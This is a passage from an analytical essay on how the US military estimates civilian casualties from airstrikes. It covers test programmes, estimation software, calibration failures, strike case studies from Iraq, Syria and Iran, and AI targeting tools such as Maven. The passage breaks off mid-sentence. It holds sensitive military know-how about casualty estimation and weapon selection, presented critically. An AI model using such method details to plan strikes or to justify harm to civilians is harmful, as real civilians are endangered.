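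A series of larger tests began in July 2020. Naval Surface Warfare Center Dahlgren Division's *NSWCDD Engineers Lead Tri-Service Testing Program Aimed at Improving Munitions Strike Methodologies* (2021) describes one of the first eight, in which engineers set off a 500-pound bomb in the soil beneath a 2,500-square-foot concrete-block building. They wanted to measure the blast and secondary debris, and to learn how likely the debris was to injure civilians. The JTCG/ME paid for the programme, which was led by engineers at Dahlgren, the Virginia base where Bugsplat originated.

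Engineers first use the test measurements to improve a detailed simulation, which runs on a cluster of powerful computers and lets them study more bombs, soils and buildings than they could afford to test. They then use the test data and the simulations to create or revise what they call "faster-running codes", simplified models that give staff in the field a quick answer. DCiDE relies on such models, but DOT&E's reports do not specify whether they run inside DCiDE for each strike or only supply numbers for its tables. If they run inside it, a second analyst with a worksheet could no longer check every figure.

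Michael Gallamore, a physicist and the programme's technical lead, said the faster codes' estimates were "very conservative". In some cases they almost ruled out missions that forces could probably have carried out. His remark is good evidence that some of the predicted hazards were too large, because his team had compared the codes with tests. It does not show that casualty estimates were too high overall, because the test buildings were unoccupied and the tests could not correct the population tables.

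If engineers revise a radius from 55 metres to 45, a strike with a house 50 metres from the aimpoint changes from "high" to "low". The new answer may well be more accurate, but as with Bugsplat, the greater precision also allows some attacks that a cruder estimate would have stopped.

Later tests covered more situations. In fiscal 2022 engineers exploded munitions inside buildings and in the ground near a structure that recorded the shock. In 2023 and 2025 they tested munitions buried beneath two-storey buildings. The 2025 tests also covered camouflets, underground explosions that leave a cavity without breaking the surface. A camouflet should throw out far less soil and rock than an explosion that forms a crater, so planners would want to know how deep a bomb must go to produce one.

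DOT&E wrote in 2025 that engineers had used the programme's data to develop and validate methods for predicting building debris, so the old admission that no one had characterised this debris is at least partly out of date. DOT&E also reported in 2022 and 2023 that the JTCG/ME had reduced the margins of error in its radius tables. DOT&E did not publish the new radii or the comparisons with test results, so outsiders cannot tell how much the margins shrank, or for which weapons.

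Developers sometimes deliver a new tool before it has passed its checks. In fiscal 2025, researchers delivered the first version of software that estimates the risk of brain injury from a large explosion, mainly for troops who call in strikes close to their own position. They planned to verify and validate it the following year.

The JTCG/ME produces the weapon data, sponsors the tests and validates the tools that use the data. The work therefore stays with people who know the subject and can see the secret tables, but the group is judging its own products. DOT&E reports on the group every year, but it also oversees the group as one of its investment programmes, so it is not independent either.

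The group has also begun to collect records of real strikes to help validate its weaponeering tools. In fiscal 2023 it gathered more than 90,000 "strike products" (records such as mission reports, graphics and video) from three regional commands. One strike may produce several. These records could show whether a bomb did the expected damage to a building, but they are less likely to show how many people were inside.

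### Users in the field and experts at home

The JTCG/ME offers staffs in the field a second opinion, as Dahlgren did in the days of Bugsplat. In this service, called reach-back, experts at home prepare an analysis package for them. DOT&E's yearly figures give some idea of how many people use the tools and how often they get this help.

| Fiscal year | Users of all JTCG/ME tools | Training | Expert support packages |
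|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About 26,000 people | 40 classes, over 500 students | "Multiple" |
| 2023 | About 26,000 people | 28 classes, over 300 students | 13 |
| 2025 | About 18,000 accounts | 24 classes, over 450 students | 7 |

The fall from 13 packages to 7 in the last column is weak evidence that deliberation has moved from central experts to users in the field. A single package could cover one aimpoint or a whole campaign, and some packages dealt with weaponeering or the results of past strikes and had nothing to do with civilians. Staffs may also have had fewer difficult targets in 2025, or taken their questions to experts in their own service.

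The low totals are more informative than the fall. In fiscal 2025 the JTCG/ME's tools and data supported more than 500 strike packages, each with several combinations of weapon and target. Even if each of the seven expert packages concerned a different strike package, that would be about one in seventy. The group's experts evidently did not examine most strikes individually, but influenced them through tables and software they had prepared before anyone chose the target. That was probably also true in 2023, so the figures do not show a recent change.

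The user numbers are even weaker evidence about deliberation. They cover all the group's tools, including those for air combat and cyber operations, and the users include laboratories and offices that buy weapons. DOT&E also switched from counting people to counting accounts, so the apparent drop from 26,000 to 18,000 may not be real. DOT&E's reports don't include the information a researcher would need to find out whether deliberation had moved: how many estimates each headquarters made, how long they took and how often someone changed the plan as a result.

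Army training is better evidence that the skill has spread. The Army Multi-Domain Targeting Center runs a precision fires course that teaches students to locate targets and estimate collateral damage. It is open to fire-support sergeants, warrant officers and several kinds of officer. Fire-support specialists who finished their initial training after 18 November 2015 do not need the course, presumably because their training already covered the material. Estimation had become one of the basic skills of soldiers who direct artillery and air strikes, though training alone does not show how many of them made estimates in combat.

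### What analysts still learn by hand

The qualification course for CDE analysts still mostly teaches the method. The 2026 syllabus from the Joint Targeting School has three hours on casualty estimates, two on level 4 and an hour and a half on weaponeering. Students also work through 28 practical exercises, averaging about 25 minutes each. They use the radius tables, a worksheet for the aimpoints and another for casualties, so they must find each number and decide where it goes.

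The course spends one hour on software, compared with four in the 2009 course, even though DCiDE became compulsory in the meantime. The school says it keeps software out of the examinations because some of the places that teach the course have limited software. This may also explain the short lesson.

In the practical examination, students with an electronic worksheet have 90 minutes and students with a calculator have 105. If the extra 15 minutes fairly reflects the time the worksheet saves, the calculations take up only about a seventh of the time. Students spend the rest reading the problem, measuring distances and choosing the right table, and a program that only did the calculations would leave that work to the analyst. DCiDE saves more time because it also draws the areas and makes the graphics.

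Analysts learn to use the program itself mainly in the units that certify them for real strikes, where the quality of instruction probably varies more than it does in the course. Someone who has done the calculations by hand should notice if DCiDE gives 150 for a house that should give 15. But they would have no reason to doubt a result of 15 for the house whose third floor was missed, unless a colleague looked at the image again.

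## Whether the estimates matched what happened

If an analyst miscounts the floors of a house, the estimate will be wrong, but the staff will find out only if someone compares it with what the bomb did. The US military has rarely made that comparison. Outside researchers have tried, using incomplete records, and found strikes that killed dozens of people when the staff had expected no civilian deaths. Those records can't establish how accurate the estimates are in general, but they are good evidence of where the worst errors come from.

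### Accuracy and four kinds of error

Predictive accuracy is how closely the estimates for a group of strikes match the casualties that follow. Suppose a staff carries out five strikes, each with an estimate of 4 casualties. Four cause no casualties and the fifth causes 20. The predicted and actual totals are both 20, so the average error is zero. But the estimates were off by 4 in four strikes and by 16 in the fifth, an average miss of 32 ÷ 5 = 6.4 casualties. The estimates were well calibrated overall, but because all five were the same, the commander could not have used them to tell which strike was the dangerous one.

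An estimate can go wrong in four ways. The staff may choose the wrong target, so that the people they mean to kill are civilians whom the estimate does not count. They may choose the right target but misjudge the number of civilians nearby. The weapon may do more or less damage than the model predicts. Finally, the staff may skip the estimate, or conditions may change after they make it, as when someone walks into the area while the bomb is falling.

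Better software can correct the third kind of error directly, because new test data improve the hazard radii. Faster software also gives a hurried staff less reason to skip the estimate. But no such program will detect people nobody has seen, or show that the staff has picked the wrong house.

Anyone who compares estimates with results also has to decide what counts as an error in the estimate. The standard method leaves out passers-by and secondary explosions, so a strike can kill people the estimate did not cover even when the analyst follows the method perfectly. A test of the method alone might exclude such strikes, but a commander who wants to know how many people will be hurt needs a test that includes them.

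### Lewis's call for calibration

In 2010 the Joint Staff's *Joint Civilian Casualty Study* called on the military to validate its estimation tools with real-world data, according to Defense Daily. Larry Lewis, an analyst of military operations, wrote it with Sarah Sewall, who had voiced doubts about Bugsplat before the invasion of Iraq and evidently still had them seven years later. The recommendation is evidence that this validation was missing, but it doesn't show how far off the estimates were.

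Lewis and a co-author repeated the call in 2018 in Just Security's *Civilian Casualties*, the source of the criticism that no one had ever calibrated the process. It is a short article with no data of its own, though Defense Daily calls it a study. Lewis was well placed to know whether anyone had done the calibration, but he did not claim to know what it would show. He and his co-author proposed comparing estimates with the results of strikes to find situations in which the method regularly went wrong. If it overestimated casualties in some of them, a correction would give commanders more freedom to attack.

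The two authors suspected that the estimates were more often too low, because the military had trouble detecting the people it had killed. Drone video might show several bodies while dozens more lay under the rubble. *Legal Implications of the Defect in Pentagon's Civilian Casualty Assessments*, a follow-up article in Just Security, argued that undercounting deaths after strikes could distort what staffs expected from later ones.

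Undercounting casualties seriously hinders calibration. Suppose a hundred estimates predict 100 casualties in total, the strikes cause 200, and the military detects 60. An analyst would need to double the estimates to match the true total, but one relying on the military's count would conclude that they should be cut by 40 percent.

When Defense Daily asked Lewis in 2021 whether DCiDE had helped to reduce civilian casualties, he replied that "we don't really have an answer". He said calibration was lacking because no office was responsible for it and no one had set aside money for it.

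### The Pentagon's casualty files

The largest public collection of evidence comes from a New York Times investigation reprinted by The Pulitzer Prizes (Khan, 2021). Azmat Khan used freedom of information requests and lawsuits to obtain 1,311 of at least 2,866 military assessments of reported civilian casualties from airstrikes in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. The military had judged 216 of the reports "credible", meaning the strike had more likely than not hurt civilians. The newspaper visited the sites of 60 credible cases, and in 35 of them it found the exact place and survivors or witnesses.

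Khan sorted the credible cases by what had gone wrong, first using the military's files and then using the visits. The categories overlap, and the published article omits some figures.

| What went wrong | Share of credible cases in the files | Share of casualties in the files | Share of cases visited | Share of casualties at sites visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff mistook civilians for fighters | 4% | – | 17% | Nearly a third |
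| Staff did not detect civilians | About a fifth | Slightly under a fifth | 37% | Nearly three-quarters |
| Someone entered the area after the weapon's release | More than half | 10% | – | – |
| The strike set off other explosives | – | Nearly a third | – | Half |

The last two rows describe causes that the standard method leaves out. If few cases involved both causes, together they produced about two-fifths of the casualties that the military acknowledged. Even a program that followed the method without error would not have predicted those casualties.

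The gap in the first row, between 4 percent in the files and 17 percent on the ground, is probably due to how the military investigated. In the 1,311 assessments, investigators visited one strike site and interviewed witnesses or survivors in two cases. They relied mostly on aerial video, and a drone operator who mistook a farmer for a fighter may well make the same mistake when watching the recording. Lewis and a colleague had warned of this in a dissenting footnote to the Joint Chiefs' 2018 review of civilian casualties. Lewis had tried to analyse the casualty files as a group for that review, and told the newspaper that almost all his findings were cut.

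Khan's main article does not say how often planners had foreseen the harm, but it describes individual strikes in which they had not. On 6 January 2017 American aircraft bombed what planners believed was a headquarters for foreign fighters in Mosul's Zerai neighbourhood. They had prepared the strike in advance and expected no civilian casualties, but it killed 16 civilians in three family homes. The military then rejected the report of their deaths, partly because of 82 seconds of video, and did not acknowledge them until September 2020. Until then, anyone comparing official predictions with official results would have counted the Zerai estimate as correct.

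In 2015, planners prepared a night attack on a car-bomb factory in Hawija, north of Baghdad. Dutch aircraft were to drop the bombs, and the Dutch military accepted only strikes with an expected civilian toll of zero. The planners changed the munitions until their model predicted no civilian deaths. In their assessment, the nearest civilian object was a shed. During the strike, the explosives in the factory blew up, sending out a shock wave visible on video more than 750 feet away, and as many as 70 people died. Many of them were displaced families living in abandoned houses in the industrial zone.

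Hawija is the clearest known example of a staff adjusting a strike to reach a particular estimate. The planners changed the weapons, as the method prescribes, and the model may have been right about the bombs' direct effects. But the estimate of zero covered only part of the danger, because the target was a factory full of explosives with apartment buildings nearby. The approving officer was supposed to weigh the risk of a secondary explosion separately, and the estimate may have made that risk easier to neglect.

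In another case, a person judged the risk to civilians better than the analysis did. Surveillance video taken before a March 2016 strike on a suspected chemical weapons plant in Mosul's Yabisat neighbourhood showed ten children near the target. Military officials classed them as "transient" and decided that a night attack would not harm them. A representative of the US Agency for International Development objected that parents in a war zone were unlikely to let children stray far, so the families probably lived there. The officials overruled her, and the strike killed 21 members of an extended family who had sat down to dinner. This was a deliberate strike with several stages of review, so lack of time does not explain the error.

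Khan's sample is good evidence about how strikes go wrong, but it can't be used to calculate how often estimates are wrong. Suppose a staff estimates zero civilian casualties for each of 1,000 strikes, and 50 of them hurt civilians. A researcher who reads only the files on those 50 will find a wrong estimate every time, although the staff was right about the other 950. A strike with an estimate of 10 that hurts no one produces no casualty file, so the sample also leaves out such overestimates. With only 35 sites, a few very deadly strikes can dominate the casualty shares, so those shares are imprecise.

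The visits support Lewis's suspicion about undercounting. Where journalists or aid groups had already investigated on the ground, the military's death tolls roughly matched theirs. In the other credible cases, the newspaper found nearly twice as many civilian casualties as the military acknowledged.

### Raqqa and the limits of judging each strike

The research organisation RAND studied the 2017 battle to take the Syrian city of Raqqa from Islamic State. Its researchers interviewed more than 80 people and examined strike logs and casualty assessments, according to RAND's essay *Civilian Casualties: Lessons from the Battle for Raqqa*. Most of the strikes were dynamic. The American-led coalition acknowledged 178 civilian deaths, while outside groups counted at least 744.

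Official and outside death counts for Raqqa differed by more than a factor of four, so no one could have used Raqqa to calibrate the method without first settling how many people had died. RAND blamed the casualties mainly on conditions in the city and poor intelligence. It did not accuse the coalition of breaking the law of war and found that the Defense Department had followed its own procedures, according to Military Times' *Pentagon policies don't do enough to prevent harm to civilians* (2022). If that is right, following the existing rules more strictly would not have prevented most of the harm.

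RAND also criticised coalition forces for judging strikes one at a time. In a passage quoted by Military.com's *Military's Bloody Battle for Raqqa Seen as 'Cautionary Tale'* (2022), it said they "focused intently on the civilian casualty risk for each strike" but largely ignored the long-term effect on people's livelihoods. CBS News' *Battle for Raqqa offers "cautionary tale" on harm to civilians* reported that the battle left an estimated 60 to 80 percent of the city uninhabitable. If a bomb wrecks an empty apartment block, a casualty estimate of zero is correct, but the families who lived there have no home to return to. Many such strikes can do enormous damage to a city even if every casualty estimate is accurate.

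A study of one siege can't show how accurate estimates are elsewhere. Raqqa was crowded, the Americans had few troops there, and Islamic State used residents as shields. The staffs had little time and poor information, so collateral damage was much harder to estimate than in a planned campaign against isolated military sites.

### The Mosul strike of 17 March 2017

The strike in Mosul's al-Jadida district that killed more than 100 civilians is the best documented failure of prediction in the war. The staff correctly identified the snipers they were targeting but were wrong about how many civilians were there, and the explosion had far larger effects than expected. No one had made even an informal estimate just before the attack.

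*Executive Summary of the Investigation of the Alleged Civilian Casualty Incident* (Isler, 2017) gives the official account. Iraqi troops began advancing at about 7 a.m. and came under fire from two Islamic State snipers on the second floor of a house. Iraqi commanders requested a strike. At an American-led strike cell in Erbil, staff considered what they knew of enemy activity, past reports of the civilian population and the position of the Iraqi troops. The approving officer, Brigadier General John Richardson, chose one 500-pound-class guided bomb with a delayed fuze. It hit the house at 8:24 and was the sixth of 81 weapons that the coalition used to support the Iraqi troops that day.

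Engineers later calculated that the bomb alone should have damaged no more than 16 to 20 percent of the building, at the front of the second floor. But Islamic State had stored explosives at the back. The bomb contained 192 pounds of explosive, and investigators estimated the hidden explosives at 768 pounds or more. Together they came to about as much as a 2,000-pound bomb holds. The house collapsed, killing 101 civilians on the lower floors and four more next door.

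Other counts varied widely. A US military record published by Airwars (2022) lists 61 deaths reported by the Iraqi military, at least 137 bodies reported by civil defence workers at the scene, and local reports ranging from 230 to 520. Even for this strike, the most closely investigated of the campaign, a comparison of estimated and actual deaths would depend on which count the researcher accepted.

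Suppose the strike cell had used DCiDE in the time available. Its answer would have depended on what the staff entered:

- If the staff had treated the house as a purely military position, the method would not have required a count of the people inside. Only the neighbours would have mattered.
- If the staff had treated it as an ordinary home, the population table would have supplied a figure. With the floor area and daytime density of the two-storey house in the earlier example, the result is 4.8 × 2 = 9.6, or 10 casualties.
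- If the staff had known that 101 people were inside, and the hazard radius covered the whole house, the estimate could have been 101.

A more realistic blast model could have lowered the third estimate. The model would not include the hidden explosives, so if the bomb affected a fifth of the building and the people were spread evenly through it, the prediction would be about 20 casualties. Even that prediction might have stopped the strike, if Isler, the investigating officer, was right that Richardson would have refused it had he known how many people were in the house.

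Better information about the residents could therefore have saved them, even with the same physics, which probably made no difference to the outcome. A quick program might have helped indirectly, if a blank field for the number of occupants had prompted someone to ask. A shared record of civilian movements that staffs could search while planning a strike, which Just Security proposed in 2018, would have been more useful. Coalition observers had seen Islamic State force families out of their homes in the district, and a planner with those sightings on a map might have wondered where the families had gone.

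Isler concluded that the strike was lawful and that Richardson "could not have predicted" the presence of civilians. Iraqi soldiers had faced the area for three days and could see the house, but neither they nor the coalition's intelligence had noticed anyone sheltering there. A neighbour had invited the displaced families in, and fighters could move between buildings through holes in the walls. Isler also judged that no one could have foreseen the combined effect of the bomb and the explosives.

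John Emery, a scholar who has written about Bugsplat and the ethics of targeting, told Defense Daily that the US had killed the civilians negligently. He said planners had assumed away a risk that their own earlier assessment and the nature of urban warfare should both have made obvious. He argued for using the smallest possible bomb, even if it might not destroy the target, and for pilots to accept some danger to themselves. The cell had other bombs to consider, including a 285-pound one and low-collateral versions of the 500-pound bomb. It usually kept the low-collateral versions for strikes on protected buildings such as schools and hospitals.

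Emery's proposed remedy might not have worked, because a smaller bomb could still have set off the explosives. His criticism of the prediction is more persuasive. Defense Daily described Central Command files that conflict on whether the staff had information pointing to a high risk of civilian casualties, and the staff had no recent video of the house. No one could reasonably have predicted 101 people in that particular house, but that is different from predicting that some civilians might be sheltering in a residential district where fighters were driving families from their homes. Isler's public summary does not mention that planners had skipped the informal estimate. He did recommend new tactics to reduce the danger to trapped civilians, which suggests he thought the military could learn to anticipate such cases.

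### The civilian harm reforms and their reversal

No one had acted on such lessons partly because doing so was no one's main job. In the RAND essay on Raqqa, the researcher Michael McNerney said the Defense Department had no permanent staff whose sole priority was preparing the military to reduce civilian harm. The Pentagon set out to change this in 2022 with an action plan on civilian harm. The plan called for real-time mapping of where civilians were and deeper analysis of the risks before an attack, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026). Those measures addressed the error of miscounting people, which better weapon data cannot fix.

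The Pentagon opened a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence in 2023, and that December it issued an instruction standardising its assessments of civilian harm. Commands had to set up cells to collect reports, including those from outside groups, and people directly involved in a strike could no longer assess it. The assessments had to identify causes as well as count casualties. A 2024 instruction also required periodic reviews of the standard method. Together, these requirements could have produced what Lewis had asked for if reviewers compared the new records with the original estimates rather than only updating the tables.

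The center had 40 staff in January 2025 and nine by the end of the year, according to an unreleased Pentagon report cited in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026). The center also scrapped a database of civilian harm records and developed an AI assistant to speed up assessments. Defense officials told Turse that the remaining staff could not investigate major incidents such as the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

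The loss of the database may affect accuracy more than the new assistant does. An assistant can help a small staff process reports faster, but calibrating the estimates requires years of consistent records of who was hurt, where and why.

The cuts met resistance in Congress and within the military. Lawmakers warned that the administration might be breaking the law (Rose, 2026, *Hegseth "defunded, impeded" efforts to protect civilians, lawmakers say*). Senior officers had advised Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to keep the programme, and by August 2026 a partial restoration seemed possible (Rose and Allam, 2026, *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*). The following month, the US sent no delegation to a meeting at NATO headquarters of a civilian protection group it had helped to found (Allam and Rose, 2026, *US absent as western powers meet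 on wartime protections for civilians*).

The Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, still has to report civilian casualties to Congress each year. Its *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations*, released in August 2026, states that American operations killed 153 civilians and injured 243 in 2025, all in three airstrikes in Yemen.

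| Strike in 2025 | Killed | Injured |
|---|---|---|
| Sanaa, 6 April | 5 | 25 |
| Ras Isa port, 17 April | 80 | 171 |
| Saada, 28 April | 68 in the report's table, 47 in its text | 47 in the table, 68 in the text |

Someone evidently swapped the two Saada figures in one of the two places. If the text is correct, the total for the year is 132 killed and 264 injured. That total may rise, because US Central Command was still assessing 15 other incidents in Yemen. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) noted that the count leaves out everyone killed in American strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific.

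For all three Yemen strikes, the units involved interviewed no witnesses and visited no sites, relying on intelligence, imagery and public sources. The Department of War did not publish what planners had expected, so a member of Congress can learn that the Ras Isa strike killed 80 civilians but cannot compare that number with the estimate made beforehand.

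## AI systems that supply or speed up the estimate

An analyst who uses DCiDE still has to find the houses near a target, count their floors and choose a population figure. Newer AI systems can do some of that searching, and a few can suggest what to attack and with which weapon. News reports often lump all of this together as "AI targeting", but the systems take over different parts of the work. There are three degrees of automation:

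- Calculation software does the arithmetic on entries that people make.
- Input software finds the entries, such as the number of people near the target, the use of a building, or changes since the last image.
- Proposal software suggests a target, a weapon and an estimate together, and people accept, change or refuse the package.

If, as before, the two-storey house with a night estimate of 15 really has three floors, the estimate should be 22. With calculation software, an analyst who miscounts the floors gets 15. Input software might count the floors correctly, but it might also list the house as an empty warehouse, and the analyst would then have to catch the mistake. With proposal software, the commander may see only a recommended attack with "15" beside it, and possibly nobody on the staff has looked at the building.

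### Palantir's search for civilians

In June 2025 engineers from Palantir, an American data-software company, demonstrated two pieces of input software in Washington, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* The Collateral Concern Check searches lists of civilian places for anything within a chosen distance of a proposed target. It always searches the no-strike list, and commanders choose the other lists, the distance, and how many times staff must repeat the check during planning.

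This automates part of level 1 of the standard method, in which an analyst looks for everything civilian within range. It is quick and isn't subject to fatigue, but it can only find sites that have been recorded, so an empty result may mean either that there is no school nearby or that nobody has listed it. The no-strike list can be out of date, so Palantir suggested adding other sources, such as mobile phone locations and recent photographs from social media or aid groups.

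Doubling the search distance from 300 to 600 metres quadruples the area and, in an evenly built town, returns about four times as many records. Staff with too much to read might shorten the distance, but if it is shorter than the weapon's hazard radius, the search will miss homes that the bomb could damage.

The other tool, Target Workbench, has an optional AI component that scans reports, photographs and video for signs of civilians, including people passing through. A user confirms or rejects each detection, and the confirmed ones can go into later checks. The Air Force uses Target Workbench, but whether it uses the AI component is not public.

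Software that detects people better would help staff who had not noticed anyone. It would have done less for the family in Mosul's Yabisat neighbourhood, because officials had already seen ten children on video and dismissed them as "transient".

### CNA's proposals

Three years before Palantir's demonstration, *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) proposed several kinds of software to supply inputs to the estimate. Larry Lewis, who had called for calibrating the estimates, wrote it with Ilachinski for CNA, a research institute that works for the US military. They drew on CNA's analysis of several thousand incidents in which military operations had harmed civilians.

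One proposal was for software that would watch the area around the target while the crew concentrates on the target itself, and warn them if someone else appeared. This would partly make up for the standard method's exclusion of passers-by. But in more than half of the credible cases in the Pentagon's files on Iraq and Syria, someone entered the area after the weapon was released, when an alert is useful only if the crew can still steer the weapon away.

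Lewis and Ilachinski also proposed software to compare the images behind an estimate with ones taken just before the strike. If three cars are now parked outside a house that had none, there may be visitors inside. The standard method deals with this risk through rules on the age of imagery, which test for change less directly because an image can be wrong after a day or still accurate after six months.

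They also suggested that software could warn a crew when it is no longer following the vehicle it started with, or point out a red cross or red crescent that people had missed. Australian forces had already tested the recognition of protected symbols in field experiments.

Lewis and Ilachinski of CNA then applied their ideas to the American drone strike in Kabul in August 2021, which killed ten civilians, seven of them children, according to Lawfare. They concluded that several of the ideas could have helped to avert the strike. The result is encouraging, but the test is weak because they already knew what had gone wrong. They also did not measure how often the same software would have raised false alarms in other strikes.

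There is no public evidence that American forces have fielded an alert tied to the collateral damage estimate. In 2022 Lewis and Ilachinski wrote that they saw no military seeking new capabilities for their value in protecting civilians. Lewis made a similar complaint in O'Connor's (2026) Newsweek analysis, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, saying that militaries rarely ask for such features in AI tools, "so they don't get them".

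Software similar to CNA's image comparison existed by early 2026. According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reviewers who noticed an anomaly could send a target for analysis by software that compares satellite images in fine detail. CNA's version would have run without a reviewer first having to suspect a problem.

### Maven and the estimate

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts cope with more drone video than they could watch. The present Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds, also helps plan strikes. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described its use in Iran at a Palantir conference in March 2026, and the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* summarised his account. By that account, Maven combined radar signals, imagery and intercepted communications into one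 picture of the battlefield, identified which unit was best placed to strike a target, and generated courses of action, including the direction of attack and the munitions.

Maven is therefore at least partly proposal software, but there is no public official description of it calculating civilian casualties, or of when analysts using it made their estimates. In its account of fiscal 2025, DOT&E placed estimation in DCiDE, part of the larger targeting program DIEE, and did not mention Maven.

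Maven most likely supplied targets and possible attacks, and staff made any formal estimates in DCiDE. Even then, Maven would have influenced the results, because the munition largely determines the hazard radius. When staff accept the suggested weapon, they settle much of the estimate before the CDE analyst starts work. The analyst can still ask for a different fuze or a smaller bomb, but has to reopen a plan that already looks complete.

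DOT&E also reported that DIEE can now exchange data with MARS, a Defense Intelligence Agency repository of intelligence, and WARPATH, a program still in development that tracks work on each target across offices. WARPATH is supposed to reduce duplicated effort and support "targeting at scale". Much duplicated effort is waste, but sometimes it means a second person looks at the same building, and staffs would have to preserve that second look deliberately.

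In June 2025, an Air Force squadron at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada tested another AI tool, which gives recommendations to teams handling dynamic strikes, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

| System | Degree of automation | Status |
|---|---|---|
| DCiDE | Calculation | Fielded |
| Collateral Concern Check | Input | Demonstrated in 2025 |
| AI option in Target Workbench | Input | Demonstrated in 2025; the Air Force uses the main application |
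| CNA's alerts for passers-by and for changes since the estimate | Input | Proposed in 2022 |
| Comparison of satellite images | Input | Available on request by early 2026 |
| Tool tested at Nellis | Proposal of actions; estimate not described | Tested in 2025 |
| Maven Smart System | Proposal of targets and munitions; estimate not described | Fielded |

### The opening of the war on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, with the help of Maven. O'Connor wrote that the total had reached 13,000 after a month. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said in March that AI tools helped leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react".

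Neither figure shows how many targets Maven found. Some of the sites had been in American databases for years, and the software may have sorted and ranked these rather than found them. Even so, officials told Bloomberg that work on target lists had shrunk from hours to minutes, as Torpey reported in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (2026).

By July, Cooper was reportedly telling Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory. Israel had faced a similar shortage in Gaza. According to a Washington Post investigation described by Air & Space Forces Magazine, its forces used AI tools to generate new targets after using up a list compiled over years. They also reportedly raised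 the number of civilian casualties they would accept when targeting a senior Hamas member from one to 15. The Israeli military has said that human analysts make the final decision and that its strikes comply with the law.

Supplying targets faster and raising the limit on casualties are separate choices, but their effects multiply. If a staff strikes twice as many targets and the average casualty estimate also doubles, the expected harm quadruples.

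### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. Accounts of the death toll differ. O'Connor reported 156 civilians killed, including 120 children, and Torpey reported at least 123 children killed. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), senators cited reports of at least 175 people killed. Iran has said that 168 children died, according to Stewart and Ali (2026).

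The school had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. A wall separated it from the compound between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images cited by Air Force Times. The school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps. But Just Security reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled the building a legitimate military target, because the label dated from its years as part of the compound.

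The military's preliminary inquiry found that American forces were probably responsible for the strike. A US official and a person familiar with the targeting confirmed this to The Washington Post (2026), which attributed the strike to a probable intelligence error. The administration has not publicly accepted responsibility, and President Trump said in March that he thought Iran had done it. The evidence against that view is strong and includes the inquiry's findings.

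Reports differ on whether warnings were ignored. According to Bloomberg, one analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that had no connection to the main targeting database. On that account, the people who prepared the strike never saw the note. *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026), a report by the Iranian state outlet Press TV citing CNN, makes the more damaging claim that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that the intelligence on targets was outdated. Both accounts could be true, since a general warning about old records is different from a note about one school.

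AI's role is the most disputed question. Officials involved in the Pentagon's review told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven. The site was entered into the system with other candidates and came out as a recommended target for the first day. Some users expected Maven to flag outdated records or contradictions in the intelligence, though it is unclear why.

Palantir replied that there was no evidence its software was at fault, and that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Semafor's sources also blamed people, and officials quoted in The New York Times called the strike "human error", according to Futurism. But if officers assumed that a program made a check it did not make, their trust in it may have contributed to the deaths even if it worked as designed. Palantir's reply does not address how well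 the staff understood the software's limits.

Early speculation also concerned Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Lawfare linked this speculation to a public dispute between the company and the Defense Department days before the strike. Futurism reported that the military kept using Claude during the offensive, although the administration had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. This use does not show that Claude had any part in choosing the school.

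More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether staff had used Maven or other AI to identify the school. The Pentagon has not answered publicly, citing the investigation, although officials told Bloomberg in September that the report had been nearly complete for months. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported in October that publication would wait until after the midterm elections on 3 November. O'Connor found that the Pentagon had still not released the findings by 26 November.

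In September, United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. In their view, it had not done everything feasible to verify the target and had been reckless about the risk. In March, Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had made the narrower criticism that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

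### The missing estimate

No published account of the Minab strike describes a collateral damage estimate, so it is unknown whether an analyst made one, what the result was, or whether Maven supplied any of the entries.

Under the standard method, the estimate would have depended heavily on the building's label. Suppose, using invented figures, that the school had 8,000 square feet of floor space and the population table listed 25 people per 1,000 square feet for a school during the day. If an analyst had recorded it as a school near a military target, with the whole building inside the hazard area and at least part of it in the inner half of the hazard radius, the estimate would have been 8 × 25 × 1.0 = 200 casualties. If the analyst had recorded it as a military building, the method would not have required a count of the people inside. With nothing else civilian nearby, the result would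 have been "low" without any casualty estimate.

DCiDE would have worked correctly in both cases. Input software might have found the mistake, but only if it had compared the latest image with one from when the building received its military label. Images from January and February 2026 would have matched, because the wall was about ten years old by then. CNA's proposal to compare images taken before and after an estimate would not have used an old enough image unless the estimate itself was very old.

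A search of public maps would have been more direct. The Decoder reported that some targeting experts have proposed an automatic cross-check against services such as Google Maps, with a person reviewing any anomaly. Palantir's Collateral Concern Check could in principle do the same if a commander chose a public map as one of its lists. There is no public evidence that anyone ran such a check on the Minab site.

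### Minutes per decision

The pace of the opening attack limited how much attention each target could get. A day has 1,440 minutes, so the time available for each decision is:

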